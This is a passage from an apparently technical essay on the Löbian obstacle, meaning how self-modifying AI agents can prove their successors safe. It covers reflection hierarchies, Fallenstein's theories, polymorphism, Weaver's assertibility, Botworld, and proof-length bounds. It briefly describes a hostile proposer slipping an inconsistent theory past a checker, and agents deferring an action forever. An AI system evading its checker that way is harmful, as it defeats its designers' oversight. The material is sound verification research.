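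Each step down also loses theorems. For example, T7 proves that T6 is consistent, and T6 does not. The *Walkthrough* gives a more concrete example, starting from PA instead of ZFC. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster, which grows new ones after each cut. The player eventually wins, whatever their strategy. For any particular height, PA proves that the player beats every hydra of that height, but it doesn't prove this for all heights at once. PA with its uniform reflection principle does prove the general statement, because PA proves that each case is provable in PA, and uniform reflection combines the cases. The *Walkthrough* attributes this to the stronger theory's proof that PA is consistent, but consistency guarantees only that the Π1 statements PA proves are true, and "every hydra eventually dies" is more complex than Π1.

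The *Walkthrough* concludes that a line of ever-weaker successors is untenable. This seems too strong when the lowest theory is ZFC, because few target theorems about a robot or an operating system would need T7. For such an agent, losing the ability to approve further successors is more serious.

### Levels beyond the finite ones

The series can continue past the finite levels by using ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. The first ordinal after 0, 1, 2 and so on is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω + ω. The theory at level ω contains the axioms of all the finite levels, and the theory at level ω + 1 adds a reflection principle for the theory at level ω. Alan Turing introduced series of this kind in 1939, adding consistency statements or local reflection at each level. Solomon Feferman extended the work in 1962 with uniform reflection.

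Their results seem to offer a way around incompleteness altogether. Turing proved that every true Π1 sentence is a theorem of some series that starts from PA and goes no further than level ω + 1. Feferman proved that every true sentence of arithmetic is a theorem of some longer series that uses uniform reflection. Pakhomov and colleagues worked out how long the series must be. A length of ω + 1 is enough for a true sentence of the form "for every n there is an m such that P(n, m)", where a calculation can settle P.

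The word "some" matters because stating that the theory at level ω is consistent requires a description of its axioms, and the same infinite list can be described in many ways. The choice of description affects what the next level proves. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, explains that Turing's proof makes no real use of the consistency statements, because it builds the truth of the sentence into an odd description of a theory.

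One such description uses a true Π1 sentence φ. It says that the theory at level ω contains the axioms of levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, and that if φ has a counterexample, the theory also contains an axiom stating its own consistency. Since φ is true, it has no counterexample, and the description picks out exactly the usual axioms. But PA can prove that if φ were false, the theory would include this extra axiom and would therefore be inconsistent. Level ω + 1 adds the axiom that the level ω theory is consistent, and φ follows.

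Anyone who accepts that last axiom because the theory is "just the usual one" has already assumed φ. Turing saw this and wrote that the completeness theorem was "of no value" for finding out what is true. Odd descriptions also endanger a proof-checking agent, because a hostile proposer could choose a false φ and present the resulting theory as the next in the series. It would look like a harmless union of levels but be inconsistent, so the designers would have to choose the descriptions themselves.

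With sensible descriptions, the infinite levels do give an agent some freedom. An agent at level ω can license a successor at any finite level, because its theory contains the reflection principle for each finite level. The designers therefore don't have to decide in advance how many rewrites to allow. The agent can choose a number, such as a billion, when it knows more about its task, but after that only finitely many rewrites remain. An agent at level ω + ω can choose twice. It first drops to some level ω + n, and n rewrites later it reaches ω and chooses again.

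Whatever level the agent starts at, the levels eventually run out. The ordinals are well-ordered, meaning every nonempty collection of them has a least member, so no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever. The *Walkthrough* compares the agent's supply of trust to a telomere, the cap on a chromosome that shortens as cells divide.

Replacing the ladder with another sequence of theories would not remove the limit entirely. Walsh reports that no program can list an infinite sequence of theories that are all sound for statements of the form "there is an m such that for every n, P(m, n)", with each theory proving that the next is sound for such statements. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, prove a related result for theories that also deal with sets of numbers. The reflection principle in line 4 covers statements of every form, so an endless computable line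 of agents must give up either the soundness of their theories or some of the trust in their successors. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* describes a sequence that gives up some of the trust, since each theory proves only that the next one's Π1 theorems are true.

### Whether a large finite number is enough

One of Open Philanthropy's anonymous reviewers thought MIRI was overlooking an easy answer: by adding reflection axioms repeatedly, the designers could let agents produce agents that produce agents, to any finite depth. Soares replied that finite approaches help "in a sense" but don't address the underlying problem. MIRI's researchers wanted to know how an agent could reason well about itself even in principle. They were not holding off on running arithmetical agents because they were unwilling to "pick a big number."

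The finite number of levels alone is a weak practical objection to the reviewer's suggestion. An agent that started at level one billion and rewrote itself every second could continue for nearly 32 years, and a program can describe the axioms of level one billion about as easily as those of level seven. The level limits only the length of a chain of successors. A T7 agent can build a thousand T6 successors if it can prove that doing so is worthwhile.

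A big number doesn't help agents on the same level, though. Two agents that both use T7 can't rely on each other's unseen proofs, and an agent that uses T6 can't rely on its parent's. Real systems would often need agents to rely on both peers and parents. A child that handed a hard problem back to a more capable parent would have to check the parent's proof line by line.

### Certified axioms in Lean

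So far the successors' theories have been getting weaker, but Amin's Lean program *climber* (2026) lets a theory get stronger. It applies the old division between an untrusted proposer and a trusted kernel to the choice of axioms. A language model proposes a new axiom schema (a pattern that covers infinitely many axioms) and a "soundness certificate", which is a Lean proof that every instance of the schema is true. If Lean's kernel accepts the proof, the schema joins the theory. Otherwise the model receives the error message and may try once more.

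The starting theory, T0, is far weaker than ZFC or PA. Its formulas are built from simple statements, a symbol for falsehood, "if … then" and a symbol "prov". It has three basic axiom schemas and one rule, which derives B from A and "if A then B". Amin proved in Lean that T0 derives only true formulas. A second theorem establishes the same for every theory the program could build, whatever schemas the kernel admits, so none of these theories derives falsehood.

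Two worked examples show that the extensions add something. The first is Peirce's law, "if (if p then q) implies p, then p", which is true by ordinary truth tables. To prove that T0 does not derive it, Amin constructed an interpretation with three truth values in which everything T0 derives has the top value but Peirce's law does not.

The second example adds the reflection principle for T0, "if prov φ, then φ", where prov φ means that T0 derives φ. The certificate is the theorem that T0 is sound. The extended theory then derives "if falsehood is provable in T0, then falsehood", which is Con(T0). Amin proved that T0 does not derive Con(T0).

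The result has the same form as Gödel's second theorem, but the reason is much simpler. T0 has no rules for "prov", so its axioms don't constrain what "prov φ" means. If we interpret "falsehood is provable" as true, all of T0's axioms still hold but Con(T0) is false, so T0 can't prove Con(T0). Löb's theorem doesn't apply to T0 because T0 can't represent its own proofs. The example shows how the approval mechanism works in a theory too simple for the Löbian obstacle to arise.

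The reflection step is a fixed theorem in the code, and the language model has not carried it out. In typical runs the model proposes Peirce's law and other classical principles, such as "if not-not-φ, then φ". Adding any one of these to T0 makes the others provable, so the theory stops growing after the first success. Amin describes the program as a one-step skeleton. A second step would need a separate "prov" for each level, which Amin estimates would take about 50 lines of changes. The soundness theorem for each new level would then follow from the general one.

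Every certificate is a proof in Lean's logic, which is much stronger than T0, so the kernel can add a schema to the theory only if that logic proves it true. The system does not prove Lean's own soundness, and neither did Amin's tower of interpreters. If Lean's logic is consistent, it can't prove a reflection principle for itself. An agent built this way could strengthen its theory many times, but it could not approve a successor if that meant trusting certificates from a logic as strong as Lean's.

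### When agents that share a theory can rely on each other

Löb's theorem prevents an agent from proving in general that its own theory is sound, but the agent can still make some useful predictions about another agent that uses the same theory. The forum post *A simple model of the Löbstacle* gives a small game in which such predictions sometimes succeed.

An infinite sequence of agents, A0, A1, A2 and so on, take turns choosing to quit, explode or continue. Quitting is worth 0 and exploding is worth −10. An agent that continues gets a reward plus the value of the next agent's choice. The reward is 1 for A0, 1/2 for A1, 1/4 for A2, and so on. If everyone continues, A0's total is 2. If A0 continues and A1 explodes, A0's total is 1 − 10 = −9. Clearly, all the agents should continue.

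Each of them has a list of claims of the form "this action is worth at least u", in decreasing order of u. It goes down the list trying to prove each claim in PA, and takes the action in the first claim it can prove.

Suppose the first claim on A1's list is that exploding is worth at least −5. The claim is false, so if PA is consistent, A1 finds no proof and moves on. If PA were inconsistent, PA would prove the claim and A1 would explode. Since PA doesn't prove its own consistency, A0 can't prove that A1 won't explode, and so can't prove that continuing is worth more than −9. A0 can prove that quitting is worth 0, so it quits if its list contains a suitable claim about quitting, even though A1 would never have exploded.

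Suppose instead that the first claim on each agent's list is about continuing, with a value slightly below the total of the payments still to come, and that PA can prove the lists have this form. Let C be the sentence "every agent continues". If PA proves C, it also proves that continuing is worth the full total, so each agent's first search succeeds and each agent continues. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □C → C. Löb's theorem, which usually blocks trust, then implies that PA proves C, and every agent therefore continues.

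The agents' proof works without showing that PA is sound, because an inconsistency in PA would do no harm here. An inconsistent PA would prove everything, so each agent would still find a proof of its first claim and continue. The post shows that the proof still works with slightly worse lists. A1 may first ask whether quitting is worth some small positive amount, no more than the payment A0 has already received. A1 would find a proof of that only if PA were inconsistent, and it would then quit, leaving A0 with its payment. But if A1 has to consider exploding before it reaches a correct claim about continuing, A0 can no longer rely on it. The post concludes that such arguments are not a robust foundation for trusting successors.

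They are even less robust for an agent with an untrusted proposer. In the game, each agent knows the order in which the next one will look for proofs. A parent that approves a successor with an unknown proposer doesn't know that order, and if the theory were inconsistent, the proposer could start by offering a proof in favour of exploding.

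## Endless chains of successors that lose no strength

A chain of agents that use descending theories has to end, because each rewrite uses up a level and no sequence of ordinals can descend forever. Researchers have found several ways to make the chain endless. In each, the parent proves something weaker than the full soundness of its child, and the designers have to supply the rest of the argument themselves.

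### An infinite sequence of sound theories

One apparent solution is to number the theories upwards. T0 gets an axiom that T1 is consistent, T1 gets one that T2 is consistent, and so on with no last theory. An agent that uses T5 would build a successor that uses T6.

Definitions of this kind pick out exactly one sequence of theories, a result by Will Sawin that Stiennon writes up in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*. This holds even though the definition looks circular, because T0 depends on T1, which depends on T2, and there is no theory to start from. However, all the theories in this simple sequence are inconsistent. To see why, let E be the sentence "from some number onwards, all the theories are consistent".

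1. T0 proves E. It has an axiom stating that T1 is consistent. T1 proves that T2 is consistent, and could verify any contradiction in T2 by calculation, so an inconsistent T2 would make T1 inconsistent too. T2 is therefore consistent, and induction extends this to every later theory. The other theories in the sequence prove E in the same way.
2. PA can carry out this reasoning, so PA proves that every theory in the sequence proves E.
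3. PA with E as an extra axiom proves its own consistency. According to E, some theory in the sequence is consistent, and that theory contains PA and proves E.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, PA with E is inconsistent. Every theory in the sequence contains PA and proves E, so they are all inconsistent.

Fallenstein, working with Paul Christiano, avoids this by attaching a condition to each axiom. Tn is PA with one extra axiom: "if n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, then T(n + 1) is consistent."

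If ZFC is consistent, no number codes such a proof. For any particular n, PA can confirm this by calculation, so Tn proves that T(n + 1) is consistent. But PA can't complete step 2, because that would require proving the condition for all n, which would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent.

To show that the new theories are consistent, Fallenstein first considers what would follow if ZFC were inconsistent. Some smallest number n would then code a ZFC proof of 0 = 1. The extra axiom of Tn would have a false condition, so Tn would prove the same theorems as PA. T(n − 1) would be PA plus "PA is consistent", T(n − 2) would add the consistency of that theory, and so on back to T0. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T0 is consistent", which is equivalent to "if T0 is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".

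If T0 were inconsistent, ZFC could verify the contradiction and would then prove its own consistency, which would make ZFC inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T0 is too. The later theories are also consistent, because each theory proves the next one consistent and could verify any contradiction in it. This makes all the extra axioms true, so the theories are also sound.

The designers don't have to rely on ZFC. Fallenstein points out that the condition can mention proofs in T0 instead. The argument then needs only the consistency of the theories built from PA by adding consistency statements a finite number of times.

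### Safety at every time and discounted utility

Since Tn proves that T(n + 1) is consistent, it also proves that the Π1 theorems of T(n + 1) are true. An agent that uses Tn can therefore prove line 4 of the licensing derivation whenever the successor's target theorem is a Π1 statement.

Some goals already have this form, such as Fallenstein's example, "do not destroy the world". If the world is computable and only a limited amount of computation can happen before time t, then a finite calculation can determine whether the world survives until t. The goal is that the world survives until t for every t, which is a Π1 statement.

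A comparison of expected utilities doesn't obviously have this form, since it may involve infinitely many future rewards, but Fallenstein and Soares rewrite it so that it does. They give each future step a reward between 0 and 1 and take a weighted sum of the rewards. The weights have a finite total, so the distant future counts for little. The target theorem, that the proposed action's sum is at least as large as the fallback action's, is equivalent to the following statement.

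For all numbers T and T′, the proposed action's weighted rewards up to step T, plus all the weight left after step T, are at least the fallback action's weighted rewards up to step T′.

The left side is the most that the proposed action could achieve, calculated with the maximum reward at every step after T. The right side is the least that the fallback action could achieve, calculated with no reward after T′. The inequality holds for every T and T′ if the proposed action is at least as good as the fallback, but fails once T and T′ are large enough if it is worse.

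For example, let the weights be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. Suppose the fallback action earns a reward of 1 at the first step and nothing afterwards, while the proposed action earns nothing at the first two steps and 1 at every later step. After two steps, the fallback action has earned 1/2. The proposed action has earned nothing, and only 1/4 of the weight is left. Any false Π1 statement can be refuted by a finite calculation, and here two steps are enough to refute the claim that the proposed action is at least as good.

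Fallenstein and Soares report that the licensing derivation works with this new target theorem, though they omit the details. The rewards, the weights and the total weight must be fractions that a program can compute, whereas the original derivation allowed EU to be any function definable in the language of set theory. The method is also better suited to proving "at least as good" than "strictly better", which is what Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to prove. Proving that one infinite total is strictly larger than another requires proving that the difference shows at some step, and the claim that such a step exists is not Π1. Designers could avoid this problem by requiring a fixed margin, such as "better by at least 0.01".

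### How much strength the sequence loses

The theories still get weaker. Tn proves everything that T(n + 1) proves, as well as the consistency of T(n + 1), which T(n + 1) cannot prove. But every theory in the sequence contains PA, so none of them is weaker than PA.

Fallenstein also measures the loss with proof-theoretic ordinals, which logicians use to rank theories by strength. The ordinal can't rise from one theory to the next, and it can't fall infinitely many times, so beyond some point all the theories have the same ordinal. An agent that starts at that point can have an unlimited line of successors whose theories are all equally strong by this measure. Fallenstein conjectured that every theory in the sequence has the same ordinal as PA but hadn't yet had time to check.

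Parents have to limit their trust to Π1 statements. In an earlier sequence by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, each theory proves the next one sound for all statements. Fallenstein notes that those theories are consistent but unsound, and that agents using them can put off pressing the button forever, because each trusts its successor's proof that someone will eventually press it. Agents in Fallenstein's version do not trust such a proof, because "there is a time at which someone presses the button" is not a Π1 statement.

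Logicians had already shown that no program can list an endless sequence of sound theories that trust one another much further than this. In *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, Łełyk and Walsh (2025) study whether sequences that no program can list would do better, and find that the answer depends partly on how the sequence is presented. An agent whose code has to find the next theory could not use such a sequence anyway.

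Fallenstein's condition about ZFC is artificial. The agent's task has nothing to do with contradictions in set theory, and the condition is there only because PA can't rule them out. It also leaves the agents unable to prove that their chain is endless. T0 proves for each particular step that the next theory is consistent, but a proof that this continues forever would show that ZFC is consistent. The first agent therefore can't rule out that the chain ends after some enormous number of steps.

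### Safety for an unspecified number of steps

Parametric polymorphism, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft also describes, lets the parent and child use the same theory. The agent proves that its action is safe for κ steps, where κ is an unspecified number.

A simple version starts with PA, adds κ to the language, and calls the resulting theory K. For every formula φ(κ, n), K has the axiom:

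If κ > 0, then for all n, if K proves φ(κ, n), then φ(κ − 1, n).

So whatever K proves about κ is true of κ − 1. Suppose a parent that uses K wants to build a child that also uses K. The child will act only if it has a proof in K that its action is safe for κ steps from the moment it acts. The parent reasons as follows.

1. If κ = 0, there are no steps to worry about.
2. If κ > 0, the child will act on a proof in K that its action is safe for κ steps.
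3. By the axiom, the child's action is safe for κ − 1 steps.
4. The child acts one step later than the parent. If building the child is safe in itself, the parent's action is therefore safe for 1 + (κ − 1) = κ steps.

The parent has proved the same target theorem that it expects from its child. The child can approve its own successor by the same argument. This can continue without end, and no agent in the chain has to use a weaker theory.

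K is consistent because its axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are true because their condition fails. Since all of K's axioms are true when κ is 0, all of its theorems are too, and that is what the new axioms mean when κ is 1. The same step leads from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and so on. The designers can therefore conclude more than the agent can. If K proves that an action is safe for κ steps, they can conclude that it is safe for any number of steps.

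The agent cannot draw that conclusion, since K can't prove that κ is larger than 5, or even larger than 0. Adding "κ > 0" as an axiom wouldn't fix this. For any sentence that doesn't mention κ, the axiom would imply that the sentence is true if K proves it, and the theory would be inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

Not knowing the value of κ keeps the agent from procrastinating. Suppose its goal is that someone presses the button within κ steps. A proof that waiting is acceptable would have to hold even if κ is 0, in which case the agent has to press the button now. No such proof exists, so the agent takes its fallback action and presses the button.

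But this agent, like the one that uses plain ZFC, presses the button now even if pressing it one step later would be worth more. Here the reason is that it can't prove that the next step counts. The agent reasons as if the world might stop mattering at any moment. This works well for goals like "never do this", where the right behaviour is the same wherever the cut-off falls, but badly for plans that accept a loss now to gain something later.

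### Inner and outer HOL

Parametric polymorphism adds trust in K as an axiom. Its successor, model polymorphism, derives that trust from an assumption about large infinite sets. Kumar and Fallenstein's slides summarise model polymorphism as a theory for κ + 1 that proves uniform reflection for the theory for κ. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a version of it in HOL4 in 2015.

Their program works with two copies of the same logic. "Outer HOL" is the logic in which HOL4 proves theorems. "Inner HOL" is a description of that logic as data, so outer HOL can prove theorems about what inner HOL proves. For example, "Suc x" in outer HOL denotes the number after x. Its inner counterpart is a small tree recording that a constant named "Suc" is applied to a variable named "x".

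Fallenstein and Kumar needed to get from "inner HOL proves the copy of φ" to φ itself. By the soundness theorem of Kumar and colleagues, anything that inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar then built a model that represents each object of outer HOL by a set and gives each constant the same meaning as in outer HOL. HOL4 proves, for the given φ, that the copy of φ is true in this model exactly when φ is true outside it.

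The software does this by producing a theorem about each part of φ, working up from the smallest parts. This takes about 1,800 lines of code in the language ML and about 1,000 lines of proof script, which others can build from *hol-reflection*.

The model needs a very large collection of sets, so Fallenstein and Kumar assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an uncountable size too large to reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets.

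The assumption limits how often an agent can use the result. To trust proofs in inner HOL, the agent must assume an inaccessible cardinal in outer HOL, and this works only for proofs that don't assume one themselves. To trust proofs that do, the agent must assume a second, larger one in outer HOL. In general, trusting proofs that assume t inaccessible cardinals requires assuming t + 1 nested ones in outer HOL.

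### One update, worked through

The operating system that accepts only updates with an identical replacement mechanism avoids this difficulty. Fallenstein and Kumar want to allow updates that change the mechanism too. They define "v is safe for t updates" to mean that system v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely through t replacements. To install v, the present system requires a proof in HOL of the following condition:

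For every t, if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then v is safe for t updates.

The number t plays the same role as κ, because a single proof must cover every value of t. Suppose the designers have verified that the original system, v0, is safe until it first replaces itself, and that v0 then installs an update, v1. For t = 3, the argument goes as follows.

1. Assume that there are three nested inaccessible cardinals.
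2. Since v0 installed v1, HOL proves the condition for v1.
3. The largest of the three cardinals supplies a model of inner HOL, and the other two lie inside that model.
4. Everything that inner HOL proves is true in the model, so the condition for v1 is true there. The model contains two nested inaccessible cardinals, so v1 is safe for two updates.
5. Replacing v0 with v1 is itself an update, so v0 is safe for three.

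In step 4, three cardinals guarantee only two safe updates, because the model uses up one cardinal. Step 5 also counts the replacement of v0, which brings the total back to three. The designers have therefore shown that v0 meets the same condition it imposes on v1. An update of the same design can meet the condition by the same proof, carried out in inner HOL, so the updates can continue indefinitely. The proof uses a slightly different model for each t, which is roughly where the name "model polymorphism" comes from.

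To conclude that v0 is safe for any number of updates, the designers need to assume nested inaccessible cardinals for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar show that this assumption is consistent if ZFC is consistent with a Mahlo cardinal. A Mahlo cardinal κ is strongly inaccessible and, among other things, has κ inaccessible cardinals below it. The designers need much less, since an inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many others below it would be enough. Set theorists often study Mahlo cardinals, but nobody can prove in ZFC that they exist, unless ZFC is inconsistent.

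This result is also somewhat artificial, because whether an operating system overwrites a file has nothing to do with the sizes of infinite sets. The system also can't drop the "if" from its condition, because HOL can't prove that even one inaccessible cardinal exists. The proof that comes with v1 therefore does not let the system conclude that v1 will be safe for one update. Designers who accept that these cardinals exist can draw this conclusion, and they write the code so that the system installs v1 without drawing it.

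### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver changes the notion of proof instead. A sentence is "assertible" if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it, whether or not any particular formal system contains that justification. Weaver adds a symbol for this notion to a theory of arithmetic, along with axioms for reasoning about it. One axiom, "capture", is that if A, then A is assertible, but the axioms do not include the reverse, "if A is assertible, then A".

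A version of the liar paradox shows why the theory can't include the reverse of capture. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is not assertible, but by capture it is assertible, which is a contradiction. So L is false. If the theory had the reverse of capture, L's falsity would imply that L is not assertible. But that is what L states, so L would also be true, which is a contradiction. Without the reverse of capture, the argument stops at "L is false" and no contradiction follows. Weaver also has to give up the law of excluded middle for sentences about assertibility, because "L is either assertible or not" would make 0 = 1 assertible.

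The theory has one more axiom, which states that all its other axioms are assertible. It can then prove that all its theorems are assertible by going through a proof line by line, since the axioms are assertible and the rules preserve assertibility. It can even prove that its own consistency is assertible. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because the theory cannot derive its consistency from the assertibility of its consistency.

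An agent can use these results if its designers adopt what Weaver calls the box rule, under which, if a sentence A permits an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. The rule covers the four situations in which a machine seemed entitled to act but couldn't.

- If the machine knows that A is provable, from an assistant or from its own reasoning, then A is assertible and the machine may act.
- If it knows that each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on is provable, then each is assertible. By another of Weaver's axioms, "for all n, A(n)" is then assertible too.
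- If it knows "A, or A is provable", then A is assertible in either case, by capture in one and by the theorem about provable sentences in the other.

The rule would be dangerous if false sentences could turn out to be assertible. Weaver proves that if the original theory is sound, the extended theory never proves a false sentence of ordinary arithmetic, or that such a sentence is assertible, or that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on for any fixed number of repetitions. Consistency isn't enough, because if the original theory is PA plus "PA is inconsistent", the extended theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

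### Weaver's line of agents

Delegating actions is harder, because the parent has to approve everything its successor might do. Weaver considers a line of agents M1, M2, M3 and so on with a common goal, and gives each agent Mn a constant κn. Under his axioms, κ1 = κ2 + 1, κ2 = κ3 + 1, and so on forever. Agent Mn acts only if it can prove that its action makes the goal "assertible κn times", meaning that the words "it is assertible that" appear κn times before the goal.

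M1 approves the activation of M2 as follows.

1. If M1 activates M2, M2 will take some action.
2. M2 will have a proof that this action makes the goal assertible κ2 times.
3. Whatever the theory proves is assertible, so it is assertible that the action makes the goal assertible κ2 times.
4. M2 takes the action, so by capture it is assertible that M2 takes it.
5. Combining lines 3 and 4, it is assertible that the goal is assertible κ2 times. The goal is therefore assertible κ2 + 1 times, which is κ1 times.

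All the agents use the same theory, and M2 can approve M3 in the same way. Each agent seems to face a stricter test than its parent, but Weaver regards the tests as effectively equivalent because the constants have no definite values.

No ordinary numbers satisfy all the axioms about the constants, because a sequence of natural numbers can't go down by one forever. The axioms are still consistent, because a proof uses only finitely many of them, and ordinary numbers can always satisfy finitely many. The first three, for example, hold if κ1 to κ4 are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Weaver assumes his earlier theorems also apply to the theory with these constants. That is doubtful for the theorem about false sentences, because it requires the original theory to be sound, and the new axioms can't all be true of ordinary numbers.

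Weaver's line also fails the button test. Line 1 requires M1 to know that M2 will do something, and Weaver suggests that M2 could have a slow but certain method to fall back on. But the derivation doesn't require M2 to use it, so M2 may activate M3 instead, M3 may activate M4, and so on. Every agent has a valid proof, but none reaches the goal. Parametric polymorphism prevents this because κ might be 0, in which case the agent has to act at once. In Weaver's line, each constant is one more than the next, so none can be 0.

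Weaver suggests thinking of κ1 as a very large, unspecified number. On that reading, the line of successors is safe but finite, much like a line of descending theories that starts at a very high level. He admits that this is artificial and sees the same artificiality in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's endless lines of agents, which he calls clever but with "a nonstandard flavor". He thinks the artificiality is probably unavoidable unless someone fundamentally changes the problem.

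### An attempt to build one in Botworld

All these constructions started as arguments on paper. Kumar and Fallenstein set out to build a toy agent that uses such methods, in a project with a recommended grant of $36,750 from the Future of Life Institute. They did so partly to see whether the details would work and partly to encourage others to develop suitable tools. According to Soares, MIRI wanted to push developers of verification software towards tools that could handle self-modifying systems, and did not intend to build practical AI systems out of theorem provers.

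The agent was to run in Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram one another. Its task was to turn itself into a provably safe agent that was also split into a proposer and a checker. "Safe" might mean that a certain robot survives, and the agent might also raise the minimum utility required of its successors.

Open Philanthropy's reviewer had found that HOL lacked a runnable checker. Kumar and Fallenstein planned to use Candle for this, but Candle and the library for model polymorphism were both unfinished when they reported on the project in January 2017. By then they had formally described Botworld in HOL, designed the agent and proved part of its correctness.

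They described two main difficulties. The first was that the agent has to run whatever proposer it is given, but the programming language CakeML had no verified way to run new code while a program was running. They got around this by pasting the proposer's code into the agent's program beforehand. The second was the size of the proofs. A proof about a successor has to include a copy of Botworld, the utility function and the machinery of model polymorphism, all redefined in inner HOL, and the time that the 2015 reflection software needed grew faster than the number of definitions. Kumar and Fallenstein started on a replacement that would treat as many of the definitions as possible as axioms.

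They concluded in their talk that building the agent looked possible but would take more effort than expected. They estimated the remaining work at 4 person-years, on top of more than 25 that had gone into CakeML, Candle and the other prerequisites. Those prerequisites have since improved. Candle was complete by 2022, and CakeML's developers later added a verified way to run new code. Kumar and Fallenstein put their code online, but they do not appear to have published a finished Botworld agent.

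More recently, the independent developer emberian took up some of the same tools in *svenvs*, which describes a system in which an untrusted program can act, or change its own surroundings, only by supplying a proof that Candle accepts. HOL4 has checked proofs that the system stays safe when it replaces its proof checker with a sound, optimised version, although nobody has yet carried out such a replacement on the running system. The case in which a checker approves a successor with a stronger logic is still assumed, not proved. emberian plans to prove it using Fallenstein and Kumar's nested cardinals and blames the delay on a lack of processing power and memory, not on a gap in the logic. Even after that computation, the guarantee will depend on the existence of those cardinals.

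## Limiting the length of proofs or weakening the logic

The theories in these endless chains place no limit on how long a successor's proofs may be. A real checker has limited time and memory, so its designers can cap the number of symbols it will read. A parent that knows the cap only has to trust finitely many proofs, which Löb's theorem does not rule out.

### Trusting proofs up to a fixed length

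From here on, □_n φ means "φ has a proof in T of at most n symbols". For any particular number n and sentence φ, T proves □_n φ → φ:

1. Only finitely many strings have n symbols or fewer, and a program can test whether each one is a proof of φ.
2. If one of them is, T can prove φ by repeating it, and the conditional follows.
3. If none of them is, T can confirm this by calculation. The first half of the conditional is then false, so the conditional follows again.

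This applies the earlier argument about a single explicit proof to a finite collection of strings. It doesn't assume that T is sound or even consistent.

These separate proofs don't combine into a single proof in T that covers every n. Every proof has some length, so "for every n, □_n φ → φ" is equivalent to □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem T proves □φ → φ only if it proves φ. T does prove that every instance is provable but, as in Weaver's example, the universal statement doesn't follow from this in T.

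Testing the strings one by one would be infeasible, because with an alphabet of 50 symbols, the number of strings of length 100 has 170 digits. A much shorter proof exists, and *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) traces it to a partial definition of truth. PA can define truth for sentences of limited complexity, though not for all of arithmetic. A proof of n symbols contains only formulas of at most n symbols. PA can therefore show that the axioms in such a proof are true and that each rule preserves truth, so the last line is true.

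This argument covers all sentences of up to n symbols at once, and its length grows only as a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. A parent can therefore prove line 4 of the licensing derivation for a successor that uses the same theory, if the successor's checker has a fixed limit and the parent has the resources to produce the proof.

### How long the parent's proof has to be

Let Con_T(n) be the statement that no proof in T with n or fewer symbols derives a contradiction. In *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, Pudlák (2016) recounts that Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that T's proofs of Con_T(n) need at least n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0, and asked whether a polynomial number is enough. Pudlák later proved that it is. He also raised the lower bound to roughly n/log² n for proof systems with a rule for naming an object once it has been proved to exist.

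Friedman's argument adapts Gödel's, using a sentence that amounts to "I have no proof of at most n symbols". The result also implies Gödel's second theorem. If T proved Con(T), which is "for every n, Con_T(n)", it could prove any instance by substituting a number for n. Writing the number takes only about log n symbols, so for large n the proof would be shorter than Friedman's bound allows.

Friedman's bound also limits what a parent can approve. By the earlier argument, a theory that proves line 4 about itself also proves its own consistency, provided it can prove that some action is worse than the fallback action. If the proof about the worse action is short and line 4 covers only proofs of at most n symbols, the same argument proves Con_T restricted to proofs up to a length just below n. The parent's proof must therefore be at least as long as Friedman's bound requires.

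Let k be the length of the longest proof the parent's own checker will read. For large k, the parent can't approve a successor with a limit of 2^k, because the required proof would be too long for it to read. Pudlák's sharper bound implies that the successor's limit can exceed k by a factor of at most about log² k. Ignoring constants, a parent that reads a billion symbols could at best approve a successor that reads about 1.6 trillion, and nobody has shown how to reach that upper bound.

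Pudlák's upper bound guarantees that a parent can approve a successor with a sufficiently smaller limit. How fast the limits shrink depends on exactly how long the parent's proof must be, as these hypothetical examples show.

| Symbols needed to approve a limit of n | First agent's limit | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n² | 1 trillion | 1 million | 1,000 | 31 |
| 10n | 1 trillion | 100 billion | 10 billion | 1 billion |
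| n | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |

In the first two rows, the agents run out of proof length much as agents with descending theories run out of levels. In the last row, they could continue forever if we ignore the rest of the target theorem. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) say it is an open question whether a proof of about n symbols exists. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* studies programs that read each other's code and search for proofs about each other before deciding whether to cooperate. They settled 69 of the 78 pairings in their main set, and the other nine depend on whether such a proof exists.

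Those pairings are difficult because one program has to prove that another's search will fail. A small program called AntiBot shows why such a proof can't always fit within the length limit of the search. AntiBot searches for a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Since the theory is sound, there is no such proof, and AntiBot defects. If the theory could always prove within the same k symbols that a search had failed, it would have a short proof that AntiBot defects, and AntiBot would have found it.

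### Successors with a stronger theory

A length limit helps less when the successor's theory is stronger than its parent's. Pudlák conjectures that T has no polynomial-length proofs of bounded consistency for T + Con(T), which adds T's consistency as an axiom. Proving a conjecture of this kind would be extremely hard, since it would also prove P ≠ NP. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) explains that if the stronger theory's proofs of a contradiction are this hard to rule out, any proof in the weaker theory will exclude only those much shorter than itself. To approve its successor, a parent would then have to read a proof far longer than any the successor could read.

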